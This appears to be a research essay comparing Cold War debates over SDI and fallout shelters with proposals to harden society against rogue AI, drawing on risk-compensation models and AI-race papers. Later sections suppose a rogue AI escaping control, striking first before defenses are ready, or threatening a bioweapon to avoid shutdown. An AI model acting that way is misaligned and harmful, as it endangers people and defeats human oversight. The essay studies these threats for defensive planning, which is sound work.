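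The Politburo discussed the summit on October 14. According to the working notes, the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Gorbachev insisted that Moscow's offers were a package, so the Americans could not have missile cuts without limits on SDI. His colleagues Yegor Ligachev and Lev Zaikov said that a separate agreement on medium-range missiles had seemed attractive at first, but both now supported the package. By October 30 the leadership was prepared to let the Americans test SDI components in the air and at ground ranges, but not in space.

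### Dropping the link to SDI

Four months later Gorbachev gave up part of the package. The American visitors had advised Soviet officials in February 1987 to negotiate each subject separately. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, gave similar advice at a public forum in Moscow. According to notes from a Politburo meeting that month, published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev thought Reagan wanted to secure SDI's future before leaving office, and that negotiating on Reagan's terms would only give Reagan time to do so. He said the best way to impress world opinion was to "untie the package" and offer to cut 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles.

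By the end of the month, Moscow was willing to sign a treaty on medium-range missiles without any limits on SDI. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. The Soviet Union also agreed to destroy the Oka, a new shorter-range missile that its generals wanted to keep.

The Soviet Union's decision to stop linking the INF Treaty to SDI was a narrower retreat than is often claimed. The American arms negotiator Edward Rowny recalled that in the autumn of 1987 the Soviets tried again to tie the treaty to concessions on SDI. At the Washington summit that December, Gorbachev told Reagan to go ahead and deploy SDI if he wanted to, but said it was a waste of money and would not work. Westwick shows that Moscow still kept tying cuts in long-range weapons to SDI until 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped that demand without approval from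 the heads of the military and intelligence agencies who usually decided such questions.

### Weapons designed to defeat SDI

During the negotiations, Soviet engineers worked on ways to get missiles past an American defense. Some of this work dated from 1984 or earlier, but the Politburo called for a coordinated program two days after the Reykjavik summit. The resulting program reached the Defense Council, a body of senior political and military leaders, in July 1987. One part of the program was for improving missiles and the other was for attacking American satellites.

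Soviet missile designers wanted engines that burned out sooner, coatings that absorbed heat, and warheads that could maneuver or glide. They also studied giving their heaviest missile eight second stages instead of one, so that space-based weapons would face eight targets while it was still climbing. The Soviet Union did not deploy any of these measures. They were contingency plans for a failure of arms talks or a US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s.

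By 1990 only three of the anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests:

| Project | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Albatros | A long-range missile with a gliding warhead | Missile cancelled in 1989; two flights of the glider in 1990 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptors launched from missile silos | One test flight in November 1990 |
| IS-MU | An improved version of an older anti-satellite weapon | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |

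Fear of SDI was only one of the reasons for these projects. The design bureau behind Albatros was the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, and SDI gave it a way to get one. The Foreign Ministry tried several times to end IS-MU to help the arms talks, but the defense industry saved it by arguing that the country would need it against SDI satellites or as a bargaining chip.

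In a short article, Podvig (2013) wrote that by Soviet estimates, countermeasures would have cost no more than 5 percent as much as a Soviet version of SDI. The estimate in the longer paper covers only the anti-satellite part, which would have cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. This is good evidence that Moscow expected to be able to attack SDI's satellites cheaply, but it does not include the cost of new missiles.

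### Whether SDI helped or hindered arms control

Podvig concludes that SDI hindered arms control and led the Soviet Union to start new offensive programs. He notes that Soviet military and industrial estimates did not specifically cover SDI until about 1985, after Moscow had agreed to resume arms talks, and that Moscow's main negotiating positions had not changed since 1983. SDI therefore probably did not bring the Soviets back to negotiations. Once talks resumed, they would not agree to cuts without limits on missile defense. Podvig adds that Gorbachev hoped an agreement would help him restrain his defense industry, which told him that no reductions were possible while SDI continued.

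The opposing view is that SDI pressed the Soviet Union, with its weaker economy, toward concessions and reform. Yonas quotes the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought the program might have pushed Soviet leaders "over the edge." The best documents for this view are the paper on the Soviet lag in space-based defense and the notes by Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, which record Gorbachev's remark about an arms race beyond Soviet strength. Supporters can also point out that Moscow eventually signed the INF Treaty even though Reagan refused to trade SDI away.

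The evidence that economic concerns mattered to Soviet leaders is stronger than Podvig allows. He writes that the cost of the arms race ranked low among Soviet concerns at the time of Reykjavik and did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988. But after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that an agreement would have created better conditions for economic development, and he called this "the main thing." Kataev's papers come from the part of the government that built weapons, so they may not show how much Gorbachev worried about the economy.

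But Gorbachev was talking about the whole arms race, and most of its cost was unrelated to SDI. Few projects in the Soviet response were new, and most never got beyond research on paper, so they could not have strained the economy much. Velikhov and another of Gorbachev's scientific advisers, Roald Sagdeev, later rejected the idea that SDI had brought down the Soviet Union, although both had reasons to play down an American success. Yonas, who had nothing to gain by belittling his own program, also thought it had achieved far too little to have that effect.

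Both sides can explain Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to untie the package. On the pressure view, Moscow gave in because Reagan held out. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders became willing to reduce their forces because they had learned how to defeat SDI. The timing is a problem for his account, since the full set of countermeasures did not reach the Defense Council until five months after the decision. A January memorandum had already described many of them, so Gorbachev may have known enough by then. In the February notes, though, Gorbachev talked about public opinion and Reagan's tactics.

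The records most clearly support Podvig's argument about delay. Ligachev and Zaikov had considered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles in October 1986, but the Politburo rejected it because it would have split the package that tied those missiles to SDI. Moscow chose to link the two, so it shares the blame for the delay with Washington, but it would have had much less reason to do so without SDI.

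### Did Moscow fear a first strike, and did it act more dangerously?

Some Soviet officials feared that SDI would help the United States strike first. Andropov's accusation is weak evidence because he made it in public, but Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, told the closed Politburo meeting of October 14, 1986, that whichever side dominated space could deliver the first strike. Gorbachev was less certain. In March 1986 he had asked his advisers whether they should stop being so afraid of SDI, and he spoke of an "obsession" with it. Officials who did not expect a full American system before 2010 probably did not expect an attack under its protection soon. Shultz told Yonas years later that Gorbachev had believed the Americans already had working SDI technology. That is hard to reconcile with the Soviet estimates, though Gorbachev may not have believed his own experts.

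Fear of a first strike would be most dangerous if it led Moscow to put its forces on higher alert or plan to launch them earlier. Neither Podvig nor Westwick describes such a change in response to SDI. However, Kataev worked on weapons programs and arms control, so his papers would be unlikely to show one. The Soviets walked out of arms talks in late 1983 because American missiles were arriving in Europe.

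The new weapons would have had mixed effects on crisis stability. Harder silos would have made Soviet missiles safer from a first strike and reduced the pressure to launch them quickly. Anti-satellite weapons would have been more dangerous, because an attack on American satellites might have looked like the start of a nuclear war. At one point Soviet planners discussed deploying as many as 100 Naryad-V interceptors. Podvig argues that if the arms talks had failed, such weapons would have made the nuclear balance less stable even if SDI never worked.

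### Did SDI make Washington bolder?

Reagan had no deployed missile defense, so SDI could have emboldened him only through his belief in a future one. His most confrontational policies toward Moscow were already in place when he announced it. He had been increasing military spending since 1981, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" two weeks before the announcement, and NATO had decided in 1979 to put new American missiles in Europe. American forces invaded Grenada in October 1983 and bombed Libya in 1986, but neither country could threaten the United States with nuclear missiles, so interceptors would not have changed the risk of either operation.

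Reagan became more conciliatory toward the Soviet Union as SDI grew. He resumed arms talks, met Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and mid-1988, and said in Moscow that his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era. This counts against the idea that faith in a future missile defense made him reckless. But it doesn't show that SDI had no effect on him, because Gorbachev, a very different leader from his predecessors, came to power in the same years.

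SDI did make the United States unwilling to compromise on the program itself. Reagan gave up the chance of a historic agreement at Reykjavik to protect it. The following year, in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, he complained that the Soviet package at the summit was aimed at "killing" the program. This was a firm negotiating position, which is different from risking war because one feels safe. Podvig thinks SDI instead emboldened people in Moscow, by strengthening the officials who benefited from the arms race.

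### Why an unbuilt defense caused a reaction

Soviet missile designers would have been too late if they had waited to see whether SDI worked. A missile designed in 1987 would have entered service in the mid-1990s and might still have been in use after 2010, when Soviet officials expected the United States to have a full defense.

Arms control created a similar problem. Suppose a country has 10,000 warheads and expects 2,000 of them to survive a first strike. If the enemy later builds a defense that can stop 1,000, the other 1,000 will still get through. But if the country first cuts its warheads by half and the same share survives, only 1,000 will be left, and the defense could stop them all. A government asked to make such a cut therefore has good reason to worry about a defense that might not exist for 20 years. This helps explain why Gorbachev linked deep cuts to SDI even though his experts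 doubted that it would work.

SDI affected Soviet domestic politics while it was still only a plan, because Soviet designers needed only an American program to point to when they proposed their own. Most of what they proposed was still unbuilt when relations improved, so their government could drop much of it cheaply. Some of the work outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union. Russia tested the Albatros glider again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its answer to the new American missile defenses.

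## The case that hardening society against rogue AI could embolden developers and states

Some researchers now want a kind of civil defense against artificial intelligence. They worry about people who use AI to attack others, and about rogue AI, meaning a system that pursues harmful ends outside its developers' control. Much of the work on these dangers involves changing the AI itself, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Societal hardening instead makes infrastructure, institutions and people harder for AI to damage, much as a fallout shelter protects people without stopping a missile. This protection could also lead developers or governments to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

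### What hardening would involve

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace a harm from the use of an AI system to the first damage and on to the wider consequences. Society can step in at any of these points, as three measures show:

- **Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. This denies an attacker something the attack needs.
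- **Patching infrastructure.** Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in the software that runs power grids and hospitals before an attacker finds them. Two American government research agencies have already paid for work of this kind.
- **Isolating networks.** If an attack succeeds anyway, operators can cut off the infected systems and run hospitals on backup power while engineers restart the grid from a plan they have rehearsed.

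Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling the AI itself will become harder as more people can afford to build it. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also cheaply remove the safeguards from some models, and thieves can steal others.

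More recent work adds to the case. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns of military programs that could attack infrastructure without human supervision. It answers the objection that such agents would be too brittle to work alone by noting that computer networks are more orderly than a battlefield. Jackson's RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), recommends resilience at every level from the household to the federal government. It draws on civil defense, which Kahn once worked on at RAND, as a model. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because companies are adding unpredictable software to systems already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure.

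### How a safety gain can raise the risk

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely canceled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* applies the same idea to AI, in a model with one AI lab and two possible outcomes. Either the lab's system causes a catastrophe, which counts as zero, or it works and the lab benefits. The model has four quantities:

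- C is how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it, measured by how much the lab gains.
- S is the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have done.
- k is how much better the lab considers life without advanced AI than a catastrophe.
- P is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Trammell sets it at e^(−C/S), so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it.

The lab chooses C to make P × (C + k) as large as possible. A small increase in C raises the second term by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers P by a proportion of 1/S. The lab stops where the two are equal, which gives

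C = S − k.

If S is less than k, the lab deploys nothing. Otherwise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

When k is zero, S drops out of the formula, so the chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. The lab cancels the whole gain by taking more risk. When k is negative, meaning that the lab thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, it cancels only part of the gain. When k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

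The table shows the chance of a catastrophe when safety work doubles from 20 to 40.

| k | Before | After, if the lab changes nothing | After the lab responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 22% | 53% |
| 0 | 63% | 39% | 63% |
| −10 | 78% | 53% | 71% |

In the first row, the lab raises C from 10 to 30, so capability triples while safety work only doubles. The lab accepts more danger because its expected benefit rises from about 12 to 19. People who share the danger but not the benefit are worse off.

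A false belief in protection does even more harm. If S stays at 20 but the lab thinks it has doubled, the lab again chooses a C of 30, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 39 to 78 percent. The professors who wrote to Kennedy in 1961 feared the same effect from shelters that did not work.

Compensation stops when the lab has no more capability to add, either because the law sets a limit or because the lab would not want more even if it were perfectly safe. With a limit of 10 in the first row, doubling the safety work cuts the risk to 22 percent. With a limit of 30, more safety work first raises the risk to 53 percent and then lowers it, but the risk doesn't fall below its starting level until S passes 60, three times its original value. Trammell thinks air travel followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there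 would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying regularly, further improvements made each flight much safer.

Hardening fits the model most directly when it keeps an accident from becoming a catastrophe. Other measures, such as backup power for hospitals, would make a disaster less harmful, which lowers k. Suppose S stays at 20 and hardening halves k from 10 to 5. The lab then raises C from 10 to 15, which increases the chance of disaster from 39 to 53 percent. But each disaster is half as bad, so the expected loss falls from about 3.9 to 2.6. More frequent AI accidents would therefore not prove that hardening had failed.

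### Whether developers are holding back

In the model, fear of a catastrophe restrains the lab. One reader told Trammell that this did not describe AI, because developers were going "approximately full steam ahead." If so, they have no caution to give up, and safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, but he expected more once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. He did not claim to know how strong the effect would be for AI.

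Road safety gives some reason to doubt that people usually cancel out the benefits of protection. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an article by a member of Bernardi's group, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones helped, but governments also enforced speed limits, and society became less tolerant of drunk driving. In Trammell's terms, those last two changes limited C, so the fall in deaths does not show what seat belts would have done alone. Trammell thinks that safety measures usually do some good, partly because people take time to change their behavior.

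### Earlier releases and a calmer public

The first of the four ways protection could increase danger is by emboldening leaders, who in the case of AI include the heads of companies. Bernardi and colleagues come close to recommending the kind of risk-taking a critic would fear. They write that hardening can make it safer for developers to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run and modify it. Without hardening, they say, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm is to restrict such releases. Allowing more releases on this basis is a real benefit if the defenses work, but if they turn out to be weak, the developer cannot recall the copies.

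Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a company gives a small group early access to a new system so that society has time to prepare. This slows down a company that would otherwise have released the system to everyone at once. But a company that would otherwise have kept the system private might decide to release it because defenders get a head start. An outsider who sees only the announcement cannot tell which has happened. Internal records of what the company planned before it considered the defenses would be much better evidence.

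The known examples don't show that hardening society has emboldened developers. Trammell suggests that training models on human ratings of their answers made them more reliable and may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. That is a guess, and it concerns a change to the AI rather than to society. Bernardi and colleagues mention Mistral, a French developer that released some models without safeguards and said this would "empower users to test and refine moderation." Mistral left protection to others, but it did not claim that society had become safe enough for the release.

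Research on AI races is mixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing the same risk of disaster. The firms can race forever only if that risk is low. Hardening society could therefore lead two cautious firms to race if it lowered the shared risk far enough.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a developer's position in the race matters more than society's defenses. Human participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved players ahead faster, but raised their chance of a setback after winning or tying. The paper reports that falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, a lagging developer will choose unsafe development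 whether or not society has protected itself. But the experiment doesn't test hardening directly, because the players risked only their own winnings, whereas hardening mainly reduces the harm to everyone else.

The public might also demand less caution. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, complaints about car safety peaked in 1965, a few years before deaths began to fall. Visible harm can create pressure for regulation. If good defenses keep most AI accidents small, voters may see little reason to restrict AI companies, even while the worst possible accident becomes more severe. Hardening could also make the public demand more caution, because a city that rehearses for an AI attack on its power supply may alarm its residents, as the evacuation plan did in Cambridge.

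### What rival governments might fear

Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. If a company gave its best flaw-finding model to American defenders six months before anyone else, American systems would become safer during that time, while some Chinese systems would keep flaws that Americans knew how to find. Beijing could not be sure that Washington would use the model only for repairs. This worry is stronger for specialized systems that only one country uses than for common programs, because a published patch for a common program protects everyone who runs it.

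A government may also come to see hardening as a way to win an AI race. Jackson describes five such races between nations, including races to build human-level AI, to use AI in the military and to spread it through the economy, and argues that resilience helps in all of them. On this view, a country's long-run success depends on how much benefit it keeps after losses from accidents, and a country that loses less in each accident can accept the risk of adopting AI faster. Kahn had made a similar case for shelters.

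Jackson's argument could also give a government that accepts it less reason to race. It implies that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still overtake the winner by managing the risks better, so coming second would be less of a disaster. Jackson presents resilience as a hedge for both leaders and followers, and the effect on racing depends on which part of the advice a government takes.

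### Deterrence by sabotage

The closest parallel to missile defense comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains the paper's argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, which could discourage both from starting them. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

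*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate. A state could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, and in an extreme case could destroy data centers or the chip supply. The Allies similarly sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear program, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran's with malware.

Under this arrangement, each country's AI projects stay exposed, as cities did under the ABM Treaty, so strong protection for those projects would weaken the deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would be left, which would be "dangerously unstable." A government may doubt that its rival would start a war over a data center, and it could be wrong. The rival might also attack before the protection was complete, a possibility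 Lewis Strauss raised about shelters in 1958.

Protecting a data center is different from protecting a hospital, but some measures do both. A more secure power grid benefits AI projects as well as homes. Technicians who can isolate an infected hospital network can do the same for an AI lab. Governments also have good reasons to secure the labs themselves, since criminals could steal a dangerous model from a poorly guarded lab. It would be hard to secure a lab against other intruders without also protecting it from a rival's saboteurs.

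Hardening could weaken the deterrent effect of threatened sabotage even if it did not embolden the labs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives two motives for sabotaging a rival's AI project: fear that the rival will gain a strategic advantage and fear that its AI will escape control. A country that expects to withstand a rogue AI has less of the second fear, so its threat to stop a reckless foreign project is less believable, and the project may go ahead. That country would also be less likely to bomb a data center in a panic, which is a point in favor of hardening.

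These dangers matter less if the deterrent would not work, and several critics doubt that it would. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* says that such a policy needs a threshold at which outsiders can detect progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to sabotage one another in any case, and that it is better to turn this impulse into a stable arrangement. If they are right about the temptation, protected labs would still be unsafe to build even if deterrence failed, because a government that could not see inside a well-defended foreign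 lab might assume the worst and attack it.

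## Where the nuclear argument fails to carry over to AI

The critics of shelters and missile defense were thinking of one opponent and one kind of weapon, and several of their premises are false or doubtful for AI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends Cold War thinking to people who study AI, if they use it with discernment. Few writers on AI discuss fallout shelters, so the comparison is mostly inferred from the Cold War record, but their work on related questions can be used to test it.

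### An adversary that watches and reacts

The argument that protection frightens the adversary depends on an opponent who can see the protection, interpret it, and respond, as Moscow could if the United States built shelters or evacuated its cities. When a hospital installs backup generators today, there may be no rogue AI to alarm. Rival governments can still react to some kinds of hardening, but a rogue AI has little in common with the Soviet leadership. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that defense planning focuses on human opponents and overlooks the threat of a powerful, self-directed AI.

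The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the best objection in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he argues that AI systems would not need a government to fight a war, since a swarm of identical agents could do it. Humans who feared an AI's growing power might attack it before it became too strong, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first.

Goldstein doesn't discuss hardening, but his model suggests how it could provoke an attack. Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning the remaining 80, war is worth 24 to it. If new defenses will cut that chance to 10 percent next year, war will then be worth only 8, and humans could offer the AI much worse terms. The AI therefore has a reason to attack before the defenses are ready. Lewis Strauss suggested in 1958 that Moscow might do the same.

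However, Goldstein expects the AI to be the side gaining power. An AI that will be stronger next year despite the defenses does better to wait. Humans are then the side with a reason to attack early, because a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also argues. Hardening would slow the shift in power and give humans less reason to attack.

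Goldstein's model also covers only AI systems of roughly human power. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. His objection therefore applies only to systems in that range, and it is a reason to build defenses before any of them exist. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a robot insurgency in which participants also wanted stronger infrastructure and a response plan in place before a crisis, though they were worried about being unprepared rather than about provoking anyone.

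### Retaliation and the first strike

Critics feared missile defense because it might stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had already been hit. Repairing a flaw in a power grid has no comparable effect, and it makes waiting safer for humans by reducing the damage if an AI attacks first.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities. The authorities either trust the AGI or shut it down before it can cause trouble, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. Shutting it down loses its benefits, but trusting an AGI that then fights is a catastrophe.

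Suppose that in the game, shutting the system down means a loss of 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100. The authorities should shut it down once they think the chance that it will fight is above 10 percent. If hardening cuts the loss from a catastrophe to 50, they can wait until the chance reaches 20 percent. This makes them less likely to destroy a useful system because of a false alarm, but they will also keep running a system that they think has a 15 percent chance of turning on them. A greater willingness to wait would have made everyone safer in a nuclear crisis, but with AI it can embolden the authorities to take more risk.

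Humans might sometimes have to fear retaliation from an AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that a rogue AI could demonstrate a contagious bioweapon and threaten mutual destruction if anyone moved against it. Defenses against disease would weaken that threat and make the system easier to shut down. By the argument against missile defense, building these defenses is dangerous because the AI might carry out its threat before they were ready. But the threat is also the blackmail that Kahn worried about, and few people would want to leave humanity exposed to keep a rogue AI secure.

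The first-strike problem still applies between governments. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China. In its simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Later versions add the possibility of a preemptive strike.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a lesson from the Cold War that is almost the opposite of the shelter critics'. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. This resembles defending missile silos more than defending cities, since a country whose AI industry could survive an attack would be under less pressure to act first. But they also propose developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military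 forces, and Beijing might find those harder to accept than a more resilient power supply.

Protecting AI projects would also weaken deterrence by sabotage, if such deterrence works. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible and that mutual restraint combined with resilience is preferable. If that is right, hardening data centers would do little to weaken deterrence.

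### A danger that begins with the developer

A nuclear war would have started with a decision in Washington or Moscow, even if a false alarm prompted it, whereas a rogue AI would start as a developer's own product. Supporters of shelters claimed that the main benefit of boldness was deterrence, hoping that a president who stood firm over Berlin would make Khrushchev back down. A company that releases a riskier AI system has no such opponent, so boldness brings only the ordinary benefits of having the system sooner. Protection against AI could therefore still lead leaders to take more risks, but without the deterrence that was supposed to make up for them.

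Criminals and terrorists who use AI are a partial exception. Bernardi and colleagues compare measures that make an attack harder or worse for the attacker to military deterrence by denial and by punishment. But attackers can look for an easier target or a better time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of attacking a power grid in the middle of winter, or just after someone has disclosed a new flaw.

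### Those who pay and those who decide

Eisenhower could decide both whether to ask for shelters and whether to use nuclear weapons. With AI, companies decide what to release, while hospitals, utilities and governments pay for most of the protection. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies but needs action from a much wider group, including Congress, federal agencies and local institutions. They think the American government is bad at organizing such action. They call developers' own efforts, such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) cites an argument that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each party tends to spend too little on it.

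Protection may still embolden companies under this division, although a company is unlikely to risk much on a hospital's emergency plan that it has never seen. Trammell's notes on risk compensation assume the same division, because a company can benefit from protection it did not choose or pay for.

The law may make this worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that courts cannot hold developers liable for a catastrophe too large to insure, so courts should penalize developers when a smaller accident reveals the larger danger. Effective hardening would spare people some of those smaller accidents, but it could also give courts fewer chances to penalize a reckless developer.

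A company could also take society's defenses into account deliberately. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring resilience to inform decisions about the risks of advanced AI. A developer should know whether the places where it operates could cope with an accident. But the developer might treat an improving score as permission to release a system it would otherwise have held back. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* adapts the framework to measure what each company contributes, which would give a company less credit for defenses others built.

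### Everyday benefits and smaller disasters

Much of the hardening against AI threats is useful every year, whereas a basement full of rations was of little use unless a war came. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials help against biological attacks whether or not AI is involved. Backup power also keeps a hospital open after a storm.

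Because of these benefits, the risk of attack would have to rise further to cancel the gain from better defenses. Suppose the expected annual loss from AI attacks on hospitals is 10 units, and better defenses would halve the damage from each attack. If attacks became twice as likely, the benefit would disappear. But if the same defenses also prevented 4 units of loss a year from ordinary crime, AI attacks would have to become 2.8 times as likely to cancel the total benefit.

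Everyday uses should also weaken any effect that protection has on public attitudes toward war. People can approve of a hospital generator without imagining a war with AI, so installing one is unlikely to make such a war seem acceptable or close. However, institutions may buy only the protection that is useful in ordinary years. In the 1980s, states with more freedom over emergency money moved some of it away from federal goals. Similarly, a city preparing for both storms and rogue AI might spend nearly everything on storms.

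AI disasters also vary much more in scale than the wars Eisenhower's advisers discussed. Nixon thought the United States would be finished whether 40 million or 60 million people died, so he saw little point in shelters that would reduce the toll from one to the other. Bernardi and colleagues discuss harms as different as election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. A country can investigate a corrupted election and, in an extreme case, hold it again, and it can build spare capacity into a power grid. Partial protection is worth having against harms like these, which weakens the critics' argument that defenses save too few people to justify any added risk.

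People can also learn from small disasters. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the first internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage before better software and patching brought them under control. Cold War planners had no series of small nuclear wars to learn from about whether shelters worked. But experience with small attacks may mislead people about large ones. Staff at a hospital that has recovered from ten criminal cyberattacks know little about how it would fare if a rogue AI shut down the grid, the telephone network and the water supply together.

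### Pressure to use the safety margin

Other differences make the nuclear warning more relevant to AI. A president with good shelters would have had no general reason to seek a crisis, but an AI company can immediately use extra safety to offer a more capable product, which brings in customers and puts it ahead of its rivals. Trammell notes that the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race. Many studies in other fields have found little or no risk compensation.

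Competition also puts companies that show restraint at a disadvantage. When some people called for a pause in 2023, Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* pointed out that companies that didn't pause would free-ride on those that did. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that racing undermines the careful work needed to control AI, and that only national governments could peacefully stop a race between companies.

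Yet the harder companies race, the less cautious they already are, and the less hardening can reduce their caution. Hardening is most likely to backfire when fear of a disaster is keeping a company from doing something very profitable.

Governments might relax too. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience instead of sweeping restrictions on what companies may release, which is close to the trade a critic of hardening would fear. They argue that such restrictions achieve little for AI because the techniques for building it are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They also estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If so, a government that chose hardening over restrictions would give up only a few months' delay. The trade would be much worse if restrictions could hold back the most dangerous systems for years.

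### No Hiroshima

American leaders knew what nuclear weapons had done to two cities, though it is hard to prove how much this restrained them. No AI disaster has provided a comparable example. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction and underestimate the danger of rogue AI. The paper's one consolation is that they would also be less likely to start a war to stop a rival's project.

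Hardening against rogue AI can't make leaders much bolder if they don't fear rogue AI to begin with. The problem comes when they start to worry and someone reassures them. In 1961, physicists knew enough about bombs and fallout to show that the most optimistic survival figures assumed an improbable kind of attack. Nobody can yet calculate a city's chances against a rogue AI that way, so an exaggerated claim about AI defenses would be harder to correct.

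### Defenses against a system that keeps improving

Twelve inches of concrete blocked as much radiation in 1970 as in 1960, but a defense against AI could become useless within months if the system it was meant to stop improved itself. The Modern War Institute article considers the possibility that a superintelligence could override cyber defenses altogether. People might still trust those defenses. Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident, partly because many assume that AI will always be docile and so treat victory as certain.

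Kapoor and Narayanan offer some evidence on the other side. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders still benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that speed may help defenders more, because attackers are already fast and defenders lose most of their time putting fixes in place everywhere.

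This is good evidence about criminals with better tools but weaker evidence about a rogue AI, because the older tools did not choose targets or improve themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested," so there is little basis for confidence that they would work against a rogue AI.

### Where the nuclear warning applies most and least

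The table's ranking is a judgment based on these comparisons. The warning applies most strongly when a measure protects an AI project itself, or when a developer can cite the measure as a reason to go ahead.

| Measure | How it might add to the danger | How far the warning applies |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power and rehearsed repairs | A developer counts on them when planning a release | Very little |
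| Screening DNA orders | Officials treat one barrier as enough | Little |
| Patching widely used software | Attackers exploit a published flaw before everyone has fixed it | Little |
| Tools that detect AI-generated content | People trust tools that often fail | Somewhat |
| Early access for defenders | A company releases a system it would have kept private | Considerably |
| Resilience scores in release decisions | A good score excuses a riskier system | Strongly |
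| Protecting AI data centers from sabotage | A rival fears losing its means of stopping a project | Most strongly |

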